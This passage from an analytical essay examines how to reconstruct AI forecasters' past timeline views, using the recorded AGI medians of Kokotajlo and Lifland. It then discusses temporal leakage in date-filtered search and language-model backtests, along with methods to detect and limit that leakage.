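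This reply only partly answers the objection. Readers can see from a range that she may have changed her mind, but not when. Explaining why her view changed requires more statements from the gap, however the line is drawn.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project's history gives the quote or the reasoning behind nearly every number, so a reader can check each step. These are some of Kokotajlo's entries:

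| Date of entry | AGI median | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | A later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | The same recollection, which says that his timelines have since shortened |
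| November 2023 | 2027 | Median for when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Direct statement about AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Current forecast |

The fastest change in the table is during 2020, when Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier, from 2050 to 2030. Some of this was probably a real change of mind, since GPT-3 appeared that year. But the 2050 median is for human-level AI and the 2030 median is for a point of no return, which need not come at the same time. The 2050 median is also inferred, while Kokotajlo stated the 2030 one. We therefore can't tell from these entries how much of the 20 years was a change of mind.

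The entries for August 2021 and December 2022 both quote a remark in which Kokotajlo looks back on writing a story, presumably "What 2026 Looks Like", and recalls a median of "something like 2029." The remark implies that his median had since moved earlier, but it doesn't give the new year. The 2027 figure comes from a February 2025 post, in which he says his median had been 2027 since 2022. A strict snapshot of December 31, 2022 could therefore record his median as earlier than 2029, if he had made the first remark by then, but not as 2027. His memory may well be right. By November 2023 he was giving 2027 for a closely related question, so the strict rule loses perhaps a year of precision here.

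The history also gives two dates for when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. One quote has him joining in early 2022 with a 2029 median, while another entry puts it in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* places the hiring about a year after the 2021 story, which makes the second half of 2022 more likely. The 2029 median may therefore date from several months later than the history places it, much closer to the change to 2027. It is reasonable to date a belief by an event in someone's life, but any error in the event's date carries over to the belief.

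Lifland's early entries are similar. For 2021 he has a median of 2060, based on a remark that "before" his timelines had been roughly like those of someone he calls Holden, who gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060. The remark is another recollection, and the number comes from someone else's forecast of a differently named milestone. Lifland says he forgets why, or exactly why, he made two of his 2024 revisions. Admitting this is better than inventing reasons afterward, which hindsight bias makes easy.

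The evidence is much stronger from 2025 on. Most of Kokotajlo's entries state his view at the time and are only a few months apart, and Lifland ties most of his to particular results from the group's forecasting models. Both men's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then about a year and a half sooner in early 2026, and this broad pattern doesn't depend on any doubtful conversion.

### Personal forecasts, model outputs and headlines

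Lifland and Kokotajlo separate their models' results from their personal forecasts, which they call "all-things-considered" forecasts. In April 2025, two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He thought the model might be wrong or incomplete, and other forecasting methods gave later dates. He then added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

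A forecaster's own median can be earlier or later than their model's. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A backcaster who took the model's output as Lifland's opinion would date his coding forecast too early and his AGI forecast too late.

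A single model can produce two different central dates. The project reports both the median of many simulated runs and the result of one run with every input set to its median. Suppose, for example, that AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, and each has even odds of arriving by 2030. A run with both dates set to their medians gives 2030. But the chance that both have arrived by then is 25 percent, so the median of the simulated runs is later.

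Newspapers confused several of these numbers when they covered the group's new model around the start of 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a republished Guardian article, compares AI 2027's date for automated coding, 2027, with a new estimate in the early 2030s. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also reports a revised "doom timeline". Lifland and colleagues object that 2027 was their old mode, while the new figure came from running the model with median inputs. The newspapers also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default.

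The change is smaller when the same forecast is compared at both dates. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, or about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of the year. His median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 at the time, not the early 2030s. The headlines were right that he had moved his forecast later, but they exaggerated how far. The AI Futures Project accepts some responsibility because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A backcaster can avoid the same mistake by recording, next to each date, whose forecast it is, whether it is a mode or a median, and whether a person or a model produced it.

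### A chart of many forecasters

The AI Futures Project had a sample of only two people and could ask both what they had meant. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) covers more forecasters in less detail. Its chart has 15 rows, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Metaculus community. To be included, forecasters needed at least two precise forecasts with some indication of uncertainty, and a similar enough definition of AGI. The author notes that most famous people in AI don't meet this standard because they give no specific dates or don't update them. This selection can affect any conclusion about experts in general.

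The chart's milestone is the point at which most purely cognitive labor can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. FutureSearch concedes that applying this definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch." Loose matching distorts comparisons between forecasters more than it distorts the direction in which one person's forecasts move. If Greenblatt always forecasts the automation of AI research, his line still shows whether his forecast is moving sooner or later, even if its height isn't comparable with Lifland's. The direction becomes unreliable too when someone changes definitions between forecasts, as Kokotajlo did in 2020.

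FutureSearch also rounds the date of every forecast to one of four points: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. This makes the chart easy to read but hides some of the quicker changes in the longer history. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 between January and February 2025, both of which fall in "early 2025." The choice of statement matters far more for Lifland's "about 2023" forecast, because he gave 2050 in his last statement before that year and 2038 in his first one after it.

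Rounding also affects one of the main findings. According to FutureSearch, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved toward an earlier date. But FutureSearch also says that an update from January 2026 may appear under late 2025, and Kokotajlo's last move toward a later date, to December 2030, was made that January. The finding holds if January's revisions are left out, but it may not if they are counted. The shift toward earlier dates in early 2026 is still convincing, because Kokotajlo and Lifland both reported it themselves and gave reasons, such as faster progress in AI coding than they had expected.

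### Testing a reconstruction on hidden statements

A backcaster can test a method by hiding some of the dated statements and trying to predict them from the rest. Gill and colleagues propose something similar for historians, who would state what they expect documents to show, and how confident they are, before anyone reads them. They call this retrodiction, a word that Paleka and colleagues use instead for reruns of a forecasting system.

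Gill and colleagues describe four ways to test historians' predictions. Historians can add testable predictions to an article for others to check later, or publish what they expect to find in an archive before they visit it. They can also look for implicit predictions in older books and compare them with evidence that has since emerged. Organizers can also run a tournament in which many historians predict the contents of recently released documents they haven't seen. Tournaments take more work, but they produce enough predictions to compare methods, while a handful of tests mostly shows how one scholar did on one topic.

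The AI Futures Project's history is long enough for a small test of this kind. The test hides each entry between the first and last in turn, then estimates it either by carrying the previous entry forward or by drawing a straight line between its neighbors. Bare years are treated as midpoints, as before, and Lifland's entries for "2021" and "mid-2024" are dated to July of those years. For Kokotajlo, the test starts from November 2020 to leave out the two medians inferred from Metaculus.

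| Forecaster | Hidden entries | Average error, carrying forward | Average error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 7 | 4.7 years | 0.8 years |
| Kokotajlo | 11 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

The methods are about equally accurate for Kokotajlo, but the straight line is far more accurate for Lifland, mainly because his median fell by 10 and 12 years during two long gaps. A biographer who wants the best guess at what Lifland thought in June 2023 should therefore use his later statements. A backcaster who wants to know whether he foresaw something can't use them, because the line's accuracy comes partly from what he learned afterward.

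The test probably makes carrying forward look worse than it is. People often announce a forecast because they have just changed it, so an old statement is most likely to be wrong on the dates that have new ones. Kokotajlo repeated 2027 on several occasions, and carrying forward gets all of those right, but nearly all of Lifland's entries are revisions. The test also assumes that the recollections in the history are correct. If Lifland remembers his forecasts changing more steadily than they did, a straight line will fit his recollections well.

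Documents that turn up later would be a better test, as they would for historians. A backcaster who had only Lifland's July 2022 statement might have written "median between 2040 and 2055, 80 percent confident" before seeing his January 2024 workshop answer, and missed by two years. One miss at 80 percent confidence proves little, but after 50 such guesses about different forecasters, a backcaster could check whether roughly 40 of the ranges had contained the true answer, and widen the next ones if they hadn't. Gill and colleagues warn that some evidence will never appear and that vague guesses are easy to defend afterward, so each guess should name the exact question, date and range.

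## How is later information kept out of a backcast?

Information from after the evidence cutoff can get into a backcast even if the backcaster dates every statement correctly. Researchers call this temporal leakage. It happens in four main ways: website owners edit pages without changing the date, search engines rank old pages by what became important later, language models draw on training data from after the cutoff, and people choose questions whose answers they already know.

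Most of the measurements come from reruns, in which a current language model forecasts events that have already happened. Leakage inflates the scores of these forecasts. A backcast of a person's views has the same four problems, but it usually produces no score that could reveal them.

### Old pages with new text

In November 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Someone rerunning that question today might limit Google to pages from before the opening date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tried this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). One result was a database of missile tests from 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Another was a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text, but a list of related stories beside it included one about a launch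 in December 2023.

Checking the date on a page doesn't always help. For a question about NATO's membership, the same researchers found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war.

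Data can change in the same way. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998–2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data services no longer report the original figures. Anyone who uses those services to test what an investor could have known in 2000 is using figures that weren't available until 2002.

### Search rankings that reflect later events

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unedited. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limiting the results to pages from before 2020, and the top results were about US politics. The date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. When they searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the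 COVID-19 pandemic.

The likely explanation is that Google uses its current ranking system even when a user asks for old pages. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect this, but it would be hard to prove without a copy of Google's 2018 system. They suggest using an older ranking model or a tool that only counts matching words, although either might find much less useful material.

The same bias probably affects searches for a person's old views. A search today for what Hinton said about AI in 2020 is likely to favor remarks that later articles repeated, and journalists tend to repeat remarks that now look prophetic or foolish. A backcaster who reads only the first page of results might miss the statements that look like neither.

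### What a language model remembers

Developers usually publish a training cutoff for a language model, the date when its training data supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues advise against treating this date as a guarantee. For some developers, the date covers only the main body of training text, and they then train the model on user feedback collected after that date.

Their best-known example is suggestive but inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and when asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, it answered that it knew of none. After the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. But newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date.

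Later facts can also come from the instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chat service reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The release date is a safer limit on what a model could know than the stated cutoff, provided that nobody changes the model or its instructions afterward.

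### Questions chosen because the answer is known

Paleka and colleagues describe another kind of leakage, which they call logical leakage. The answer follows from the fact that someone is able to ask the question. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks you to predict whether humans will find alien life before 2040. You can safely answer yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the visitor couldn't yet know the answer and would have no way to grade you.

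Real test questions have the same flaw. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, and test questions must already have resolved, so anyone who takes the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. One widely used set contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and only a yes could have settled that so early. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set had this problem, as did at least 10 percent in another set.

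The answers to questions written from news reports can be even easier to guess. One set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate, admittedly subjectively, that over 90 percent of the set's questions were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

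Their remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule matters a great deal for AI forecasts because many have distant deadlines, and grading only the questions that have already resolved favors whoever expected the fastest progress. Suppose two people forecast ten AI milestones "by 2040", and three have been reached by 2026. One forecaster gave each milestone a 90 percent chance and the other gave each 30 percent. If a grader scores only the three settled questions, the first forecaster has an excellent Brier score of 0.01 and the second a poor 0.49. If the other seven are not reached by 2040, the forecasters' final scores will be 0.57 and 0.21.

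The choice of topic can have a similar effect. "Who foresaw ChatGPT?" is a natural question in 2026, but few people would have put it that way in 2019. Someone who thought carefully about household robots that year gets no credit if nobody asks about robots. A backcaster can avoid this by using questions that people were already asking at the snapshot date, such as those about milestones in the 2016 survey of AI scientists, and by including milestones that have not been reached.

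### How often does a date filter fail?

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with each question's opening date as the cutoff. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages using Google's date filter. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

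| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The last two rows may be somewhat too high, because one wrongly graded page is enough to count a question as leaking. If the grading model mistakenly gave a 4 to one clean page in a thousand, about 10 percent of questions with 100 clean pages would be wrongly counted as leaking. On 134 pages that people also graded, the model gave the same grade 76 percent of the time, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades. Such mistakes might change the percentages, but they are unlikely to account for results this large.

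Leakage was worse for older cutoffs. On both search engines, 46 to 48 percent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for questions from 2025. Website owners have had longer to update the older pages. A backcast to 2018 would probably have at least as much leakage as the audit found for 2021.

To see how much this affects scores, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Without any web pages, its Brier score was 0.244, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Clean pages made almost no difference (0.242), but pages graded 3 or 4 improved the score to 0.108.

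The test conditions favored leakage. The researchers had picked those 93 questions because Google returned at least one page revealing the answer, and in the leaky test the model saw about five pages, all with strong clues. In ordinary use, those pages would be mixed with dozens of clean ones. If the 41 percent of questions with a revealing page on Google all improved by the same amount as in this test, and the others didn't improve at all, the average Brier score would improve by roughly 0.055. This is only a rough estimate of the wider effect, but the best and worst of the four leading AI agents that Liptay and colleagues compared were about 0.03 apart, so leakage of this size could easily change which one came first.

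### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to use only information from before a specified date. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested this with two versions of the Qwen language model on three tasks: ranking stocks, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. The models had to list the facts behind each prediction, and 2.1 to 12.7 percent of those facts came from after the specified date. On questions about events after the models' training, where they could not have remembered the answer, the figure was 0 to 0.7 percent.

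In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) ran a larger test on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. They compared four methods, which differed in whether the model had date-filtered web search and whether its answer was checked for later information, which they called supervision. In the supervised method without search, the model reviewed its own answer. The supervised method with search, called TimeSPEC, split the model's explanation into separate claims and looked up when each could first have been known. It then discarded the late ones, searched again and made the final forecast from the claims that passed.

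They also weighted each claim by its influence, since a late fact that doesn't affect the forecast does little harm. To find a claim's influence, they showed the model many different combinations of the claims and measured how much the prediction changed when that claim was included. The leakage rate is

Leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim comes from after the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. If one claim in five is late but it accounts for 60 percent of the total influence, the leakage rate is 60 percent rather than 20. These rates therefore aren't comparable with those in TEMPO, which simply counts claims.

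The table gives the leakage rate and then the Brier score for the 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training ended.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the date only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Self-review, no search | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Search, no checking | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
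| Search and claim checking | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Search without checking gave the best scores and the most leakage for all three models. Claim checking removed most of the leakage and lowered accuracy slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that search and supervision are both necessary. Their conclusion is convincing for Qwen, but Claude did just as well by reviewing its own answers without search.

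The other 827 questions resolved after all three models' training had ended, so any leakage had to come from the web. The leakage rate was 17 to 19 percent with unchecked search and 3 to 4 percent with claim checking. This matches the finding from the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo that date filters are not enough.

Claim checking did less well when the outcome was very hard to foresee. In a smaller test, Qwen ranked stocks by their predicted returns over the six months from December 2019, a period that began before the world knew about COVID-19. A random order would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. With unchecked search, the model scored 0.724, but 73 percent of its influential reasoning came from later information. Claim checking reduced the score to 0.613, and 12 percent of the influential reasoning still came from later information.

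Judging leakage by what a model writes can miss later knowledge that influenced its answer. For example, a model that remembers the pandemic could favor the stocks that did well in it and then justify its choice with facts from 2019, so every claim would pass the check. TimeSPEC and the leakage measure use the same kind of claim analysis, so both could miss the same leak.

TEMPO's solution has a similar weakness. Zhang and Stadie trained the models to avoid late claims, which rely on information from after the cutoff date. The models generated several answers to each question, and Zhang and Stadie rewarded accuracy only when none of the answers contained a late claim. Otherwise, they scored each answer only on its number of late claims, giving 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. After training, late claims fell to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent.

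After this training, the newer Qwen model still scored 0.630 on the pandemic-era stocks. Before training, it had scored 0.497 on stocks from a period it couldn't have memorized. Zhang and Stadie see this as evidence that the model was genuinely predicting from older information. Another possible explanation is that it had learned not to mention what it had memorized. The two sets of stocks come from different periods, so comparing the scores can't show which explanation is right. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

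### Estimating leakage from a jump at the training cutoff

Another approach looks only at the model's errors, not its explanations. The usual version compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, it presumably memorized some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison is misleading. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training than about events a year later, so its forecasts get worse on later questions even without leakage.

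They also prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions it might have memorized, its honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1. Narrowing this range takes some outside information, such as the date of the cutoff. A model's general knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden change in error on that date is evidence of leakage. The method has five steps:

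1. Collect questions that resolved shortly before and shortly after the model's cutoff, along with a human crowd forecast for each.
2. Subtract the model's squared error from the crowd's, to allow for some questions being harder than others. The result is the model's advantage.
3. Do the same for comparison models whose own training did not end on that date.
4. Measure how much further ahead of the comparison models the model was before the cutoff than after it.
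5. Repeat the calculation at other dates, where there should be no jump.

Suppose a model's advantage over the crowd falls from 0.08 just before its cutoff to 0.02 just after. The comparison models' advantage falls from 0.03 to 0.02 over the same period, perhaps because the later questions were harder for any AI. The model's lead over the comparison models falls from 0.05 to zero, so the estimated leakage is 0.05.

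Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leaks by planting them in training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document with the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions with no planted documents.

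The method found the planted leak at the right date but overestimated its size, giving a jump of 0.052 when the true benefit averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model became more likely to answer "no" to any question. This worsened its scores after the cutoff and made the jump look bigger.

Even a faint memory of an outcome can distort a forecast's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give 40 percent to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces a squared error of b by b × w(2 − w). Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that the training data covered well, and the rise of chatbots is probably one of them.

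Among current models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Its lead over forecasts that two related models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). But only 60 of the questions were from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies showed a smaller drop of 0.034 that was not statistically significant. The second comparison also showed no significant change for three other leading models at their cutoffs. It could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so it may have missed smaller leaks.

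The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To correct a model's whole score, Zhang and Stadie use a second model that couldn't have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. They subtract the second model's decline from the first model's and add the difference to the measured Brier score. A poorly matched second model can produce a false estimate of leakage. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better match had shown no significant leakage.

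### Frozen collections and replayed markets

Researchers can avoid edited pages by saving copies before anyone knows the outcome. Liptay and colleagues did this for Bench to the Future 2, their set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 15 million documents. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company's research agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question when it is written. The forecasting agents later search only those copies, without internet access.

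Freezing the pages protects against later edits, but later information can still affect the order in which a search returns them. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the first version of the system ordered the saved pages using live Google results, and the new version uses the same search system. Freezing the pages also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ended in January 2026, appeared to use information from after October 2025, so the questions are suitable only for older models.

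The pages may also be newer than the question. One question asked whether a Nigerian university union would declare a new strike between October 15 and the end of the year. The agent's published research log includes news from about October 21, one day before the union suspended its current strike. All the agents had the same pages, so comparing them is still fair. But a reader who assumes the forecasts date from October 15 would give them too much credit.

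FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these results. It offers stock forecasts through Stockfisher, trains its forecasting agents on its saved pages, and wrote the benchmark on which its forecaster came first. Everyone who wrote the benchmark paper works there, yet the paper declares no competing interests. It acknowledges that the winning forecaster may be overfitted, meaning tuned too closely to these questions. Someone outside the company should repeat the comparison on new questions before readers rely on the ranking.

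*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model a question from Polymarket, a betting market, and lets it read only Reddit posts and comments made before a chosen date. These come from a saved archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The database checks the exact time of each one, which is much stricter than a search engine's date filter. The market's price on the chosen date provides a human forecast for comparison.

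Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, from 0.234 to 0.179 in the best case. It made forecasts worse on some topics, especially whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most such songs don't reach number one, but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that they would.

The way Ye and colleagues selected markets lets later information back in. To find questions that Reddit had discussed, they had a language model judge how strongly earlier posts supported the outcome that occurred, and they kept only the markets with strong evidence, which tends to remove those with surprising outcomes. This selection may also help explain why clean posts helped so much in their test, while clean web pages made almost no difference in El Lahib and colleagues' test.

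They also chose 216 markets with nearly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83 percent of the original markets had resolved no. A forecaster who knew only this base rate and always gave yes a 17 percent chance would have a respectable Brier score of 0.14 on the original markets, but 0.36 on a balanced set. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how well a model would have done on Polymarket.

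Two smaller leaks may remain. A 2025 language model ranks the posts, and it may have been trained on text that shows which topics later became important. The archive also excludes posts that received fewer than five points from readers' votes. If some of those votes came after the cutoff, they influenced which posts were included.

### Models whose training ends before the snapshot date

The most direct way to keep knowledge of later events out of a model is to train it only on older text. Ye and colleagues mention one project that trains a separate model for each year and another that built a model from text up to 1930. FutureSearch describes a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model on data up to 2019 and see whether it could predict events such as COVID-19.

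Such a model can't have learned the outcome from its training data, provided the dates in that data are correct. A web page from 2018 with a paragraph added in 2023 could leak later information into the training data, just as it could into search results. The larger drawback is that these models are usually less capable than the best current ones. Their results also don't show how well a particular commercial model would have done, because a model with different training may forecast differently. FutureSearch thinks going back even a year would mean using an older generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality.

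For a backcast of someone's views, that loss may matter less, because interpreting an interview is much easier than forecasting an election. An older model that can do this well enough is therefore a realistic choice for snapshots from recent years. The frozen copies of pages can come from a web archive. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies but did not test whether web archives keep out later information.

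Statistical correction is less useful here. It needs hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, and it adjusts an average score without showing which forecasts were wrong. A backcaster with six of Hinton's interviews needs to know whether each interpretation is right.

### Reading an old interview with a new model

FutureSearch points out that nobody backtests human traders, because they can't forget what has happened since. Hinton can't forget either, so the backcaster has to work from documents. If there are many, a language model may do much of the reading.

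Suppose a researcher said in a 2019 interview, "This could move faster than people think," and in 2025 said she expected AGI within three years. A model exposed to the 2025 statement may conclude that she already had short timelines in 2019. Without that exposure, it might treat the 2019 remark as too vague to support any date. Claim checking wouldn't catch the mistake, because the model can justify its answer with the genuine 2019 quote alone.

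The reader, whether a person or a model, should see only the dated text, without later headlines, editor's notes or links to related stories. Web search should be off. Each document should have its own session, since a model that has just read a 2025 interview can use information from it when interpreting one from 2019.

The reader should also quote the exact passage behind each position and leave the position blank if there isn't one. A second person can then check whether the passage supports the position. The reader could still choose the passage that best fits what happened later, so it helps to ask for the strongest passage on the other side as well.

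These rules limit the text given to the model, but its answer may still draw on its training data. To check for this, the backcaster can remove the speaker's name and run the same text again. If the answer changes, the model was probably using outside knowledge, though some of that knowledge may be legitimate, such as how the speaker had defined AGI in 2018. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out outside knowledge, because the model may recognize a famous interview without the name.

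These studies measure forecasts of events, the dates of claims or the contents of web pages. None tests whether knowing a person's later views changes how a model reads their earlier ones. The closest work may be Glasserman and Lin's 2024 study of financial forecasts. Zhang and Stadie cite it for using anonymous text to isolate the effect of later knowledge.

Researchers could test for leakage directly by giving the same old interviews to two models. Half the speakers would have changed their views considerably since the interview, and the other half would have kept them. One model would be trained before those changes and the other after. The newer model might read all the interviews differently just because it is more capable. But if its readings moved toward the speakers' later views, mainly for those who had changed their minds, that would be good evidence of leakage.

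## How do results differ when positions are scored through one lens or several?

Two backcasters can get different results from the same correctly dated evidence because they are measuring different things. In 2020 Hinton said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. He counts as a yes on whether deep learning can reach human-level AI, but as a no on whether the methods of 2020 were enough.

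A lens is one criterion, question or reader used to place a position or grade a forecast. Single-lens scoring applies one lens, such as median date for AGI, to every forecaster. Multi-lens scoring applies several, and either reports the results side by side or combines them by a stated rule. Neither term has an agreed meaning in forecasting, so these are working definitions. Two graders who read the same statement count as two lenses, and kappa, described earlier, measures how closely their readings agree.

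### How the AI Speedometer combines answers

The AI Speedometer, the chart of about 80 experts and 58 questions, uses multi-lens scoring. Its publisher, deslop.media, also releases the data in a form meant for AI agents. The chart shows current opinion, and deslop.media describes no backcasts made with it. The same method would work on old quotes, but a backcaster who used it would face several problems.

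deslop.media first reduces each expert's answers to a stance on five conditions: that AI keeps getting more capable, that companies can go on adding power, chips and financing, that their investment earns real revenue, that the job market copes with the disruption, and that governments don't interfere much. Each condition has one headline question and a handful of specific ones. The headline answer counts for half of the stance and the average of the specific answers for the other half. The result is "holds", "denies" or "mixed".

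Suppose an expert says yes to the headline question about revenue but yes to only one of four specific questions. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, her stance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

She would be a clear yes if scored on the headline question alone. The blended score puts her nearer the middle, and whether she is labeled "holds" or "mixed" depends on a cutoff that deslop.media's description of the method doesn't give.

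Each of the seven scenarios is a particular combination of stances. In the one that deslop.media calls the Monetization Gap, capability and the build-out hold up but revenue doesn't. There are two ways to work out how much support each scenario has.

The joint reading considers each expert's answers together and counts the expert as supporting a scenario only if every relevant answer they have given fits it. A missing answer counts neither for nor against the scenario. The alternative is to calculate the share of experts who agree with each condition, then multiply those shares. deslop.media uses the joint reading for its scores and the multiplied shares only for a diagram of branching paths.

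The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose a scenario needs a yes on two questions, and four experts answer like this:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | Yes | No |
| Experts 3 and 4 | No | Yes |

Suppose two of four experts say yes only to the first question and the other two say yes only to the second. Half say yes to each question, so multiplying the shares gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the joint reading, the share who say yes to both, is 0. If two experts instead say yes to both questions and two say no to both, the product is still 1/4, but the joint reading is 1/2. Multiplying can therefore overstate or understate joint support, because it doesn't account for which answers come from the same expert.

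deslop.media objects that multiplying "puts weight on futures nobody believes in." That is a good reason not to use it to describe opinion. It doesn't follow that a scenario with a joint reading of 0 is unlikely. Experts 1 and 2 might be right about question A while experts 3 and 4 are right about question B, and then a future that none of them expected would come true.

To estimate how likely a scenario is, a forecaster needs to know how the questions depend on each other. If an expert gives A a 50 percent chance, and B an 80 percent chance if A happens, her implied chance of both is 40 percent. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to collect these linked judgments by asking experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. A backcaster can't go back to 2020 and ask Hinton new questions, and people rarely volunteer conditional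 probabilities in interviews. For most old quotes, the joint reading is therefore the better choice, as long as readers understand that it measures opinion and not likelihood.

### Why a fuller record can look like a change of mind

The joint reading can mislead when the record is incomplete. Suppose a scenario requires both that capability keeps improving and that AI spending pays off. A backcaster reconstructing an expert's position as of December 2022 has one quote, in which she expects capability to keep improving. Nothing in it contradicts the scenario, so the backcaster counts her as fitting it. The backcaster then finds a 2021 interview in which she doubted that the spending would pay off, and stops counting her. On the chart she seems to have abandoned the scenario, although only the backcaster's evidence has changed.

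deslop.media reduces this problem by giving partial credit. Experts who fit a scenario earn credit in proportion to how much of it they have affirmed, and deslop.media divides the total by the number of experts who have taken a position on any of its conditions. Suppose four experts have all said yes on capability, and the backcaster has nothing from them on revenue. Each earns half credit, so the scenario scores 50 percent. A further search then finds that one of them said yes on revenue and three said no. One expert now earns full credit and the others earn none, so the score falls to 25 percent. Without partial credit it would have fallen from 100 percent to 25, so the false decline is smaller but still there.

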